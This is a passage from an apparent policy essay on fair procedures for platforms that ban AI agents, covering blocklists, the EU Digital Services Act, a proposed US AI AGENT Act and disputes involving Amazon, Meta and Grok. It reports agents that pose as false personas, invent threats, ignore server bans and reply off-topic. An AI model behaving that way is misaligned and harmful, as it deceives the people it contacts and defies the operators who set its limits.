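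A specialist may also make fewer mistakes than a tired volunteer. If the shared list's error rate were 0.5%, only five senders would be shut out and the total would fall to 2,000 blocks. A server could reduce errors further by blocking only senders that appear on two lists, but it would miss more offenders. The second list also adds nothing if its maintainer copied the first.

Kyle Kingsbury, a volunteer moderator of a Mastodon server, wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) that a wrong decision "costs a real human being their connection to a niche community." A shared blocklist would spare moderators many of these decisions, but a person listed by mistake could lose access to every community that uses it.

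Even an accurate blocklist entry can mislead if servers have different rules. datasci.social may reasonably admit only humans, but if it put every bot it turned away on a shared list, a harmless weather bot could be blocked by servers that welcome weather bots. Each entry should therefore give the reason for the ban, so that a server can import entries for threats or fraud and ignore those for accounts barred only for being automated. Entries should also carry a date and expire unless someone renews them, because an agent's operator or instructions may have changed.

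Publishing the evidence for each entry would let other administrators check it, but it could help an offender adapt. During the September registrations, IFTAS asked administrators to exchange details privately because the person responsible might be watching. A maintainer can publish the reason for an entry and its date while showing the technical evidence only to trusted administrators, who can then decide whether it justifies a block on their own servers.

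## Notice, reasons and appeal

When a Mastodon server blocks an agent because of an entry on a shared list, the agent's operator may never find out who made the entry or why. A fair process would give the operator notice of the exclusion, the reasons for it and a chance to have someone else check them. These steps take moderators' time, so a platform has to decide which operators should get this process and how much checking a case deserves.

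### Who is owed a process

The operator has the most practical claim to notice and reasons. It loses the account, answers for what the agent did, and is usually the only party that can change the instructions that caused the problem, so giving it reasons may get the fault fixed. The claim is weaker when the operator hides. Someone who runs a hundred false personas can contest their removal only by admitting to them, and a platform has no duty to search for a person who won't come forward.

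The user of a blocked assistant may not have been involved in setting it up. Suppose a charity runs an assistant that posts for people who cannot type, and one user sends abuse through it. If the platform blocks the whole service, the other users lose their means of posting, and a notice sent to the charity may take days to reach them. They need prompt notice and another way to post more than they need a hearing about another user's abuse.

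When an account is removed, its followers also lose a connection, often without knowing it. In *Zeitgeist and other fediverse LLMs*, a discussion about the Mastodon server Social.coop, one participant objected to the suspension of a software developer whom 44 of the server's roughly 1,400 active users followed. Mastodon would cut those connections silently, so the followers would not know what had happened. The same would be true of an agent's followers. They don't need a right of appeal, but a short notice in place of the profile, giving the reason for removal and the date, would let them object or look for the agent elsewhere.

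People whom an agent has deceived have a different reason to want notice. If a platform removes the false nurse from the gardening group without telling anyone, the gardeners will go on believing they knew a nurse. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online marketplaces that discover an illegal product to inform recent buyers whose contact details they have. A platform could similarly notify everyone who had a long exchange with a false persona.

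Whether an agent itself has a claim to be heard depends on whether it has interests. Even if it has none, a platform has a modest reason to read its defense, because the agent may have a better record of events than an operator who set it up months ago. But a language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with why it acted. TomWikiAssist's protests, which 404 Media quoted, left Wikipedia's editors unsure who was behind it. A sensible rule would accept an appeal drafted by an agent if a person adopts it and takes responsibility for its accuracy.

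### How much procedure is enough

American courts decide how much procedure a government owes someone with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his condition on paper. He could have a full hearing later, with back pay if he won, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before the payments stopped. The US Supreme Court ruled against him after weighing three factors:

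1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a wrong decision, and how much additional procedure would reduce that risk
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the additional procedure

Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing else to live on. Eldridge did not have to be poor to receive his benefits, and the evidence in his case was mainly doctors' reports, which officials could assess without meeting him.

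The constitutional guarantee of due process binds governments, not private platforms, so an operator cannot sue X for failing this test. A platform can still use the three factors to decide where to spend its reviewers' time. An operator loses little when a platform bars one of a hundred interchangeable personas, but a person who depends on an assistant to write may lose their only way of taking part. The risk of error is high when the platform relies on a detector's output for a few short posts, and low when it has a transcript of an agent praising a planned bombing. More procedure helps most when the operator has evidence the platform lacks, such as the agent's instructions or the documents it was quoting.

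As in Eldridge's case, most of the evidence about an agent is written, so an oral hearing would add cost without improving accuracy much. The comparison is less helpful on timing, because back pay can undo much of the harm from a mistaken decision about benefits, but a platform that wrongly suspends an election-information agent in the week before a vote cannot make up the lost time. If the platform suspends such an agent before reviewing the decision, the review has to take days rather than months.

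### The Digital Services Act's steps

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, limits platforms' discretion in striking this balance. It gives procedural rights to the "recipient of the service," which it defines as a natural or legal person, so an agent's operator can use these rights but the agent cannot.

| Step | What the DSA requires | What it means for an operator |
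|---|---|---|
| Clear terms | Terms must explain possible restrictions and any use of algorithms and human review | The operator can check a ban against a published rule |
| Statement of reasons | When the restriction starts, the platform must give the facts, the rule, any automated detection and the ways to contest it | The operator learns what counted against the agent, if the platform has its contact details |
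| Internal complaint | Filing is free for at least six months, and software alone may not decide | A person supervises the decision on the operator's complaint |
| Out-of-court dispute body | An independent certified body normally decides within 90 days, but cannot bind the platform | The operator gets a cheap second opinion, too late for an agent built for one election |
| Repeat offenders | After a warning, the platform must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content | The suspension must last a reasonable time, so the operator can expect it to end |

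The rule on repeat offenders fits agents poorly. A platform has to consider both the number of illegal posts and their share of everything the user posted. An agent with 500 illegal posts out of 100,000 has a share of only 0.5%. A person with five out of ten has a share of 50%, but has probably reached fewer people. The rule also covers only illegal content. Much manipulation is legal, so a platform would usually have to act against it under its own terms.

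The DSA's rights to reasons and to an internal complaint apply when a platform acts because information that a user provided is illegal or breaks its terms. A false biography clearly counts as information. If a platform closes an honest account only because software runs it, the platform could argue that it objected to the method of posting, not to anything the operator posted. The operator would reply that the automated posts themselves broke the terms. The wording allows both readings, so an operator excluded only for automation has a less certain claim than one excluded for concealment or conduct.

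There are two important exceptions. A platform owes no statement of reasons for deceptive commercial content posted in high volume, which covers many spam bots but not a network of political personas that sells nothing. Small companies (broadly, those with fewer than fifty staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover) have to give reasons but are exempt from the complaint and dispute-body steps. Some small organizations offer appeals voluntarily. Mastodon's *Moderation Decisions and Appeals* lets users appeal every moderation decision on the servers Mastodon runs.

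Reviews change many decisions. According to European Commission figures, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems in the DSA's first two years, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, the dispute bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These figures cover all kinds of moderation, and no separate rate for AI agents is available.

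Reversal rates also count only the decisions that somebody contested. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the rates the parties cited ranged from 58.6% of certain appealed decisions to 3.3% overall, depending on which decisions were counted. Suppose a platform bars 10,000 agents, 500 operators appeal and 150 win. The reversal rate is 30%, but the platform has admitted a mistake in only 1.5% of its bans. The real error rate could be well above 1.5% if many operators of wrongly barred agents did not appeal. A platform could estimate the real rate by also reviewing a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed.

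An appeal does little good if no person reads it. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) retells Canadian news reports about Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman whose Facebook and Instagram accounts Meta closed in September. Meta told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules" and closed her appeal within minutes. In the EU, such a vague reason would almost certainly violate the DSA, as would a complaint system run entirely by software.

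In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not let Facebook and Instagram users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. This restriction would particularly hurt operators of AI agents, because an agent's instructions and logs may be the best evidence in its favor.

### The AI AGENT Act

The United States has no general equivalent of the DSA's steps, but one bill would create some for agents on large platforms. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29, 2026, and introduced it on July 21 as S. 5051. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists him as its only sponsor and shows that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the bill as pending there and keeping the draft's main elements: a right to use agents, registration,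 duties to users, and denials that a federal agency can review. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

**The right to delegate.** Section 3(a) of the draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would let every user of a large platform appoint a registered agent to manage their interactions, purchases, posts and settings "on the same terms as a user." A platform is large if it has had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Such a platform would have to provide an interface for agents and could no longer exclude a registered agent just for being automated. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address assistants that control a user's browser, so Amazon's dispute with Perplexity could continue.

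Providers of AI agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before their agents could use the interface. The draft defines "provider" broadly enough to include operators, even a hobbyist who runs one agent for personal use. The FTC could accept a provider's own statement that it complies, and the FTC or a recognized certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The FTC could also deregister a provider whose agents violated their duties.

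Section 3(f) would let a platform deny or revoke access if the provider has not registered, the agent "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity," or the customer has withdrawn consent.

**Security denials.** A platform could also exclude an agent that failed its published privacy and security standards. It would have to report the basis for the denial to the FTC, give the provider its reasons and allow 14 calendar days (a provisional figure) to fix the problem. The platform could keep the agent out during that time. The FTC would publish each report with personal and business-sensitive data removed.

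**Appeal.** The provider could appeal a security denial to the FTC, which could restore access if the denial was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform submitted. This standard favors the platform, since a mistaken denial might survive if the platform's report was thorough. The draft sets no deadline for the FTC's decision. Only the provider receives notice, even though the right to use an agent belongs to the user.

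The reports, reasons, repair period and appeal apply only to security and privacy denials. If a platform accused an agent of repeated malicious activity, the draft would not entitle the agent's provider to any of them. The provider could still use the FTC's general complaint procedure, but platforms would have an incentive to call doubtful cases malicious to avoid the more demanding process. The draft should require the same steps in both cases, because a provider needs to see the evidence of malice at least as much as it needs to know about a weak password system.

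### Would manipulation count as malicious activity?

The draft does not define "malicious." Courts often interpret a vague word by the words around it, and the nearby word "fraudulent" suggests deliberate wrongdoing such as theft or hacking. An agent that repeatedly invents threats to get pensioners' savings would qualify under either word. A covert persona that lies about a referendum is a harder case, because fraud usually means obtaining money or property.

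The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Mark Warner, weakly supports a broader reading. Its example of a malicious app is the personality quiz that collected Facebook users' data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But the example appears in the discussion of registration, and the main complaint about that app was its use of people's data.

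The word "repeatedly" in the same phrase would protect an agent from being barred after a single manipulative conversation. "Facilitates" means nobody has to prove what the agent intended, but somebody's activity must still be malicious. A companion that makes people dependent because its training rewarded flattery might have no malicious person behind it.

A platform could rely instead on the right to delegate, which lets an agent act on the same terms as a user, and on a clause that gives the agent no greater access than the user has. If the platform bars people for inventing threats, it could argue that the same rule applies to their agents. Operators would answer that this is not among the draft's listed grounds for denial. Congress could settle the dispute by adding a ground for agents that repeatedly use specified deceptive techniques, whatever their operators intended.

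Letting the FTC hear such cases risks political interference. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, notes that the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* allows the president to fire the heads of independent agencies, and doubts that the FTC is independent enough for some of the tasks in the draft. An agency under political direction could do much more damage by deciding which political persuasion is malicious than by deciding whether an agent stores passwords safely.

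### Whom the agent must serve

The bill's duties are owed mainly to the user. An agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm or depart from the user's directions and reasonable expectations. *A Framework for America’s AI Future* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, calls this "a duty of loyalty to their user." This duty would apply to an assistant that frightens its user into buying an upgrade, and the FTC could deregister the provider.

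An agent's obedience to its user does little to protect the people it writes to. Suppose a user tells an assistant to turn the neighbors against a homeless shelter with invented crime reports. If the assistant obeys, it harms both the neighbors and the shelter's residents.

One of the agent's duties, to act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position, has no named beneficiary. The neighbors could therefore argue that a prudent representative does not invent crimes. That argument is probably too weak to rely on, because the sponsor's summary lists this duty among the "fiduciary-like" obligations, which require someone to put another person's interests first. Goodman also reads the agent's duties as loyalty to consumers and describes the bill as focused on commerce. But the draft expressly covers user-generated content, so agents would gain a right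 to post without an equally clear duty to readers.

On a literal reading, the complaint procedure is open to agents themselves as well as to users and platforms, so software could file a complaint with the FTC. The wording is probably a slip, because the sponsor's summary refers to agents' providers instead.

### The agent that appealed to toot.wales

An agent has already used a much smaller appeal system. On September 7, 2026, jaz, an administrator of toot.wales, reported that an AI agent was contesting its suspension. The agent wrote, "I believe I was compliant with your policies," and denied each activity that the server's policy prohibited, such as mirroring content and posting hashtags automatically. It also emailed the help line. jaz complained of being "rules-lawyered."

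The agent made the kind of argument that appeals are for. If the policy prohibited only those activities and the agent had done none of them, the suspension had no basis in the published rule, and a person who pointed this out would deserve an answer. jaz quoted only part of the appeal, so it is unclear whether the agent was right.

By September 16, the server had introduced fees and a requirement for a named human owner, which led Arkady to withdraw. Nothing shows that Arkady was the agent that had appealed. jaz wrote that Arkady still owed $110 for one account and one email. A few hours later, stux (2026), who runs the server mstdn.social, replaced a ban that agents had been ignoring with charges of €100 per account and €10 per email, and threatened to double them for agents that ignored the new rule.

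Requiring a human owner is the more useful condition, because it gives the server somebody to notify, question and hold responsible. The fee is meant to pay for moderators' work. Toot Wales, the charity behind the server, reports 11,226 registered accounts and relies on volunteers, so each email from an agent takes up a volunteer's free time. The server is far too small for the AI AGENT Act to cover. A platform covered by the Act would have to keep any charges for heavy use reasonably proportional to its costs and risks, and the FTC could review those charges.

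### Appeals that cost nothing to file

The effort of writing an appeal discourages people from filing hopeless ones. An agent can write a thousand appeals in minutes, each worded differently, but a human reviewer still has to read them. At ten minutes per appeal, reading them would take one reviewer more than four working weeks, and wrongly banned people would wait in the same queue.

Small communities already have this problem with applications to join. In the passage Willison quoted, Kyle Kingsbury wrote that he didn't have the time or emotional energy to keep screening out applications by language models. When fediversereport, an account that covers Mastodon and connected networks, asked how to build a community under these conditions, people suggested handwritten application letters and a web of trust, in which existing members vouch for new ones. Either would make applications harder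 to mass-produce, but would also make it harder for genuine newcomers to join if they know nobody or cannot write by hand.

A small refundable deposit might do better than a large fee. Let *p* be the chance that an appeal succeeds, *V* the value of getting the account back and *d* a deposit that the operator loses if the appeal fails. Filing is worthwhile when

p·V > (1 − p)·d

A small deposit, refunded if the appeal succeeds, can discourage spammers from appealing every ban without deterring operators who were wrongly banned. If an account is worth $20 to its operator, a spammer with a 2% chance of winning gains 40 cents on average from a free appeal. A $1 deposit would cost that spammer 98 cents on average, more than the appeal is worth. A wrongly banned operator with an 80% chance of winning would gain $16 on average and lose 20 cents to the deposit. A nonrefundable charge of $100 would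 deter both.

These figures are invented, and the method has limits because some people cannot pay online and a dollar will not deter a government that runs agents. The DSA also requires the platforms it covers to handle internal complaints free of charge. To deal with abuse, it instead requires them to stop processing complaints for a time, after a warning, from anyone who frequently files manifestly unfounded ones. When agents file such complaints, a platform should count them by operator, and it could review near-identical accounts in a single appeal.

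### A process for one suspected agent

Suppose a labeled AI agent run by a tenants' association contacts about fifty renters a day. Eleven renters report that it warned them of evictions nobody had planned. A moderator reads forty conversations and concludes that in six of them the agent invented the danger to recruit members. But the association may have eviction notices the platform has never seen.

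1. **Day 0, interim suspension.** The moderator stops the agent from sending messages but lets it read. Frightened tenants may move out or stop paying rent, and waiting for a full review could expose hundreds more. The suspension lapses after fourteen days unless a reviewer has made a decision.
2. **Day 1, notice and evidence.** The platform sends the association the rule, the six conversations without the tenants' names, an account of any part that software played, and the possible penalties. It may withhold technical signals that would help others evade detection, but it describes them in general terms and shows them to the reviewer. It also tells the six tenants that it is checking the warnings they received.
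3. **Day 8, deadline for a reply.** The association submits the agent's instructions, its logs and any eviction notices. If it does not answer, the reviewer decides on the existing evidence.
4. **Day 12, decision.** A person who did not order the suspension considers the facts afresh and gives written reasons. In this example, four warnings came from genuine notices. In the other two, the agent had mistaken a rent reminder for an eviction notice.
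5. **Return or end date.** The association instructs the agent to attach the notice to every warning, and the agent passes a new test. It returns with a limit of ten new conversations a day for a month. If the association refuses to make the change, the suspension continues for ninety days, after which the platform must either lift it or justify another fixed term.

Disclosing the evidence changed the outcome, because the platform began with six apparent fabrications and found only two mistakes. A ban on day 0 would have silenced an agent that was giving most of these tenants a true and urgent warning. The process might take a few hours of staff time, which is reasonable for an agent with a known operator and thousands of contacts. Repeating it for each of a hundred copied personas would be excessive, but their operator could receive one notice and one combined appeal.

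If an agent is encouraging somebody to commit suicide, the platform should stop the agent at once and tell those responsible for the user's safety before it debates the evidence with the operator. Even then, the suspension needs a lapse date, because without one a reviewer with a long queue could make a two-week suspension indefinite by leaving the file unopened. The operator would then have no term or criteria for return, as happened to Donald Trump after Facebook's first decision.

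## Treating like cases alike

A platform acts unfairly if it bars one agent for something it lets another account do, even if it gives every operator notice, reasons and an appeal. Consistency means treating two cases differently only if they differ in a way that matters to the rule's aim. If the aim is to reduce spam, the number of unwanted messages matters, but their language does not.

Consistency alone doesn't make a rule good, since a platform that banned everybody would be consistent. The rule's aim must also be acceptable. A company that openly aimed to protect its own assistant from competition could shut out every rival without contradicting itself.

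### Four pairs of cases

A retired teacher and a labeled agent each send an appeal for a new library to forty strangers a day. If the platform wants to spare people unwanted messages, it should cap both at the same number, because the message is just as annoying from a person. A forum where bereaved people talk to others who have lost someone does have a reason to treat the two differently, since the agent has not lost anyone.

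A platform knows who runs its own agent and can read that agent's instructions and logs. If its aim is safety, it has good reason to ask outsiders for the same information about their agents. But if an outsider provides it and the platform still refuses access, the difference in treatment is based on ownership, not safety.

If two labeled agents argue about a rent cap, one for it and one against, and both invent statistics, a platform that bars only one is judging its opinion rather than its methods. To check for this, the platform can rewrite a transcript to support the other side and see whether a second moderator reaches the same decision.

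A platform can treat both sides equally even if it bans more agents on one side. Suppose 100 agents that favor the cap and 40 that oppose it invent evidence. If the platform removes 90 of the first group and 36 of the second, it has caught 90% of each. If it removes 90 and 18, it has caught only 45% of the second group. To judge whether enforcement was fair, critics need an estimate of how many agents on each side broke the rule, as well as the number of bans.

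An AI agent that posts every local burglary report it can find could lead 100,000 readers to overestimate crime. A platform's feed could mislead as many readers by the same amount by promoting similar reports that people wrote. If the platform's aim is to prevent false impressions, both effects count equally. Once the platform has measured the feed's effect and left the feed unchanged, it can no longer justify treating the two differently on the grounds that the agent's operator wanted to alarm people, whereas nobody chose the feed's effect.

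The remedies can still differ. A platform can suspend an agent's account, but for its own feed the equivalent is to change the ranking or let users turn it off. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Pattison and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to compare an agent that selects what its users read with a neutral source, because the alternative is usually a feed that a company built to hold people's attention.

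### Delegation, transparency and proportional restriction

Pattison and colleagues defend three principles for deciding when a platform may keep agents out.

A person with the right to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent they have authorized. This does not require the agent to have any right of its own. The researchers compare the agent to someone who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot, because blocking the representative also blocks the patient.

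An obvious objection is that many services forbid customers to lend their accounts. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend who borrows a newspaper subscription gets something they would otherwise have to buy, whereas an agent does not read the news for its own benefit. This distinction holds only while the agent keeps to its user's task. An agent that also collected training data for its provider would exceed its authority, and the platform could block it.

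Platforms should disclose which agents they admit, which they block and why. Some platforms secretly block or slow agents, so a user may blame the agent for a failure that the website caused. Agents should identify themselves and the people they act for, but where a person could have visited a site anonymously, the agent could instead show that somebody had authorized it without naming them.

**Proportional restriction.** A platform may restrict agents only to address a concrete risk, and the restriction has to pass three steps:

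1. It must be well suited to achieving its stated aim.
2. No less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim.
3. Its costs must not outweigh its benefits.

A ban on all automated replies, for example, would fail the second step if a daily cap reduced spam just as much.

Pattison and colleagues define a concrete risk as a probability of harm supported by evidence about the kind of agent in question. The evidence can come from incidents, audits and observed misuse. Safety tests, including deliberate attempts to make an agent misbehave, also count if they establish a credible way for the harm to happen. A platform can therefore act before anyone is harmed. The tests in which the campaign agent tried to frighten hesitant voters would establish a concrete risk, but a high persuasion score alone probably would not.

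Legitimate grounds for a restriction include server costs, fraud, safety, other people's privacy, and conduct that would be illegal if the user did it personally. Pattison and colleagues regard three grounds as plausibly illegitimate: keeping users' data locked in, protecting a competitive position, and speculative scenarios. They think lost advertising revenue may belong with these, since the law lets people use ad blockers.

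The framework gives less protection to agents sent to persuade strangers, because those strangers have delegated nothing to them. But its list of legitimate grounds does not include manipulation. "Abuse prevention" might cover it, and the clause on illegal conduct covers fraud, but much manipulation is legal. A platform can still rely on the delegation principle, which gives an agent no more freedom than its user has. For example, a platform that forbids people to invent threats can also forbid their agents to do so.

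### Objections and replies

Platforms own their servers, and an owner can normally decide whom to admit. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court confirmed that American companies generally have no duty to help their competitors. Pattison and colleagues accept that this precedent favors the platforms and argue for new legislation, such as the proposed AI AGENT Act. They also note that screen readers and ad blockers come between a website and its user, and that the law has long protected both. The comparison is convincing for agents that read but weaker for agents that post, because a screen reader affects only its user.

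Agents can also be expensive to serve. Platforms have told the researchers that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would. The framework allows restrictions that reflect such costs. But a platform should first check which bots are generating the traffic, because by one estimate the programs that collect training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic in 2025 as agents acting for users.

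Some communities want only human members. Pattison and colleagues accept this as a legitimate ground for barring agents, for example in support groups, but they want such bans to remain exceptional and to require concrete justification. That is reasonable to ask of a network that most of a country uses, but too much to ask of a gardening forum with 300 members, since anyone who wants a forum that admits agents can easily start one.

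They consider Wikipedia's block of TomWikiAssist fully compatible with their principles because, although one such agent might do little harm, hundreds could overwhelm the volunteers who review articles. This resembles the "what if" reasoning they reject elsewhere, especially since they call the agent relatively well-behaved. Wikipedia's bot-approval rule is a better defense of the block. The rule is milder than a ban on agents, and it protects volunteers' time before hundreds of agents arrive.

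Critics also argue that autonomous agents are too dangerous to admit, because attackers can hijack them with hidden instructions, several agents can collude, and it may be unclear who is responsible. Pattison and colleagues reply that they are defending only agents with verified credentials, a limited task and a duty of loyalty to their users. The reply is fair, but it greatly narrows the principle. At the end of 2025, few agents on the market could prove to a website what they were, so most would not yet have qualified.

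*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) builds these conditions into a formal compromise between letting platforms block agents at will and giving users an unconditional right to delegate. In its model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each invest money and effort before they know how the others will behave. If the platform can block agents at will, the user and the provider invest too little, because they could lose their whole investment after adapting to the platform. If users have an unconditional right to delegate, providers neglect risks to other people. Under "certified delegation," the platform must admit an agent that meets verifiable standards, such as revocable permission, records that an auditor can check and limits on how often it sends requests. The platform may refuse any agent that fails these standards.

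Zhang and Xu's simulations use illustrative values, so they do not measure the gain on any real platform. Their model also favors platform control where harm to third parties outweighs the other considerations. This is more likely when an agent discusses politics with strangers than when it buys household goods for its owner.

### Amazon and the shopping agents

Zhang and Xu observe that one technical restriction can both promote safety and exclude rivals. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, each side emphasizes one of these purposes. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of not disclosing when its Comet assistant was shopping for a customer and of refusing to stop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, reported Perplexity's answer that Amazon wanted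 to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements. Amazon disputed this and said it feared a "degraded shopping experience," according to FindLaw. Both accounts could be true, since a retailer can worry about both its customers' passwords and its advertising income.

The Ninth Circuit paused the district court's order against Comet in March 2026, before it took effect, and lifted it in August. The judges decided who "accesses" a computer and did not rule on whether Amazon's reasons were genuine. They also considered the public interest, writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that they worried about exposing ordinary customers to criminal liability for using an agent.

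Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks how this affects customers. If they are the ones who access the site, Amazon might have claims against them instead of Perplexity.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless," according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The dispute therefore returned to the district court, where the question of Amazon's terms of service remained open.

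Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's new assistant, Muse, on September 20, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the episode as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with shoppers. The table applies Pattison and colleagues' principles to the objections that Constantin lists.

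| Amazon's objection to Muse | Assessment |
|---|---|
| It does not identify itself while browsing | Legitimate, but Amazon could admit it on condition that it does |
| It appears to capture and store customers' login details | Legitimate if true. Meta says the agent can use stored details without seeing them, which an auditor could check |
| It scrapes account data | Legitimate if it takes more than the customer's task requires |
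| It bypasses Amazon's personalized recommendations | Mainly a commercial interest, since the customer chose to shop this way |

If Muse identified itself and passed a security audit, only the commercial objection would remain, but Amazon might still refuse it access. Amazon's spokesperson said that outside applications should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate," which amounts to a right to refuse for any reason. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too. That would treat outside agents alike, but it would leave Amazon's own assistant as the only one allowed in the store.

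### WhatsApp and rival chatbots

In October 2025, Meta changed the terms of the tool that businesses use to message customers on WhatsApp, barring AI providers from it when AI was the main service on offer, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s AI rivals must have WhatsApp access*. An airline could keep an AI help desk under the new terms, but rival general-purpose chatbots had to leave, while Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed.

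The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December. Meta readmitted its rivals in March 2026 for a fee, but the Commission considered this equivalent to the ban (Houthoff, *A rare show of force*, 2026). On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to prevent "serious and irreparable harm to competition" (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

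Meta said it would appeal. It complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would use for free a product that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This is an argument about like cases, but one relevant difference is that a bakery taking orders on WhatsApp does not compete with Meta AI, so Meta has no motive to price it out. The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain.

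Meta also argued that technical pressures justified the exclusion, but the Commission rejected this, according to *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, MLex's summary of the full decision. A rule meant to protect Meta's servers would be based on how many messages a business sends. An airline's help desk could easily send more than a small company's chatbot, yet Meta's rule excluded only the chatbot.

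Neither the Amazon dispute nor the WhatsApp dispute was about influence. Nobody had to show that Comet or a chatbot on WhatsApp had manipulated a user, so neither case is a precedent for barring agents because of how they affect people's beliefs. Both are still a warning to anyone writing such a rule, because a company could use a claim of manipulation as a pretext for excluding a rival's assistant. A regulator would find that claim much harder to disprove than one about server load, which can be measured. A platform that bars rivals' agents for manipulation should therefore publish the test it used and its own agent's result.

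### Grok and the invited reply

While X was removing chatbot accounts in July 2026, its own chatbot, Grok, kept answering users who tagged it. Nikita Bier's objection to AI without a human in the loop also applies to Grok, because no employee approves its answers before they appear. If X removed the other accounts because they had no human in the loop, it treated like cases differently.

A better way to distinguish Grok from a reply bot that searches for keywords is by whether the user invited the reply. A user who tags Grok has asked for an answer, whereas the bot contacts people who have not. This difference is clearly relevant if the aim is to prevent unwanted contact, and X's reply rule reflects it. But it doesn't distinguish Grok from an outsider's bot that also replies only when tagged. X knows much less about the outsider, so it can reasonably require prior approval for that bot, provided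 that it would approve a bot with safeguards as good as Grok's and would penalize Grok for the same faults.

An invitation also matters less for influence than for spam, because one person gives it and many people read the answer. Suppose two users are arguing about a vaccine and one of them tags an AI agent, which replies in a thread that 50,000 people read. The other user may resent the reply, and the readers had no say in it. A private answer would avoid this, but it would also deprive readers of a useful correction.

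A user's invitation to an agent to reply also covers only the subject the user raised. In May 2025, Grok answered questions on unrelated topics with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorized change to its instructions. If an outsider's bot did this, a platform would have good reason to suspend the bot's replies until its operator corrected the instructions, and the platform should be ready to treat its own agent the same way.

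### May a platform be stricter with agents than with people?

People who favor a stricter standard for agents argue first from scale. Suppose a person talks to ten strangers a day and seriously misleads one in every 1,000, or about one every 100 days. An agent with the same error rate and 5,000 conversations a day misleads five people daily. To do no more harm than the person, it would have to mislead only one in 500,000 or be limited to ten conversations a day.

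A platform can fairly expect more care from an agent's operator than from any individual user. Opponents can object that 500 people with ten conversations each would do as much harm as the agent, and the platform would hold each of them only to the ordinary standard. But those people decide separately and make different mistakes, while the agent repeats one mistake in every conversation and its operator can correct it everywhere by changing a single instruction. The same reasoning applies to copies of an agent, because they share its faults.

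People and agents also differ in accountability. Fear of losing their neighbors' trust or being sued keeps many people from lying to them. An agent has no reputation that matters to it and cannot go to prison, but its operator can suffer these consequences. This argument therefore supports stricter treatment mainly for agents whose operators are unknown.

A stricter standard also harms some people more than others. A wealthy campaign that loses its agents can hire writers, but a tenants' association or a person who cannot type may have no replacement. Pattison and colleagues expect agents to give ordinary users the kind of help that mainly rich people now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. Listeners may also lose a speaker they wanted to hear, as the professors did in Mandel's case.

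These arguments justify stricter precautions for agents but not a stricter definition of manipulation. A platform can require an agent to carry a label, have a known operator and stay within a cap, because these duties address scale, copying and accountability. It has no similar reason to forbid agents from making one-sided but honest arguments that it allows people to make. Greater skill at persuasion isn't a reason either, since we don't hold a champion debater to a stricter standard of honesty than a shy speaker.

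### Testing a draft rule

A rule-writer can check a draft for unequal treatment in five steps:

1. State the aim as a harm to somebody, without mentioning agents.
2. List the evidence that the accounts the rule covers cause this harm.
3. Change one fact at a time: a person for the agent, the platform's own agent for an outsider's, the opposite opinion, a recommendation algorithm. If the outcome changes, name the relevant difference. If it stays the same, check that it should.
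4. Look for a milder measure that would work as well.
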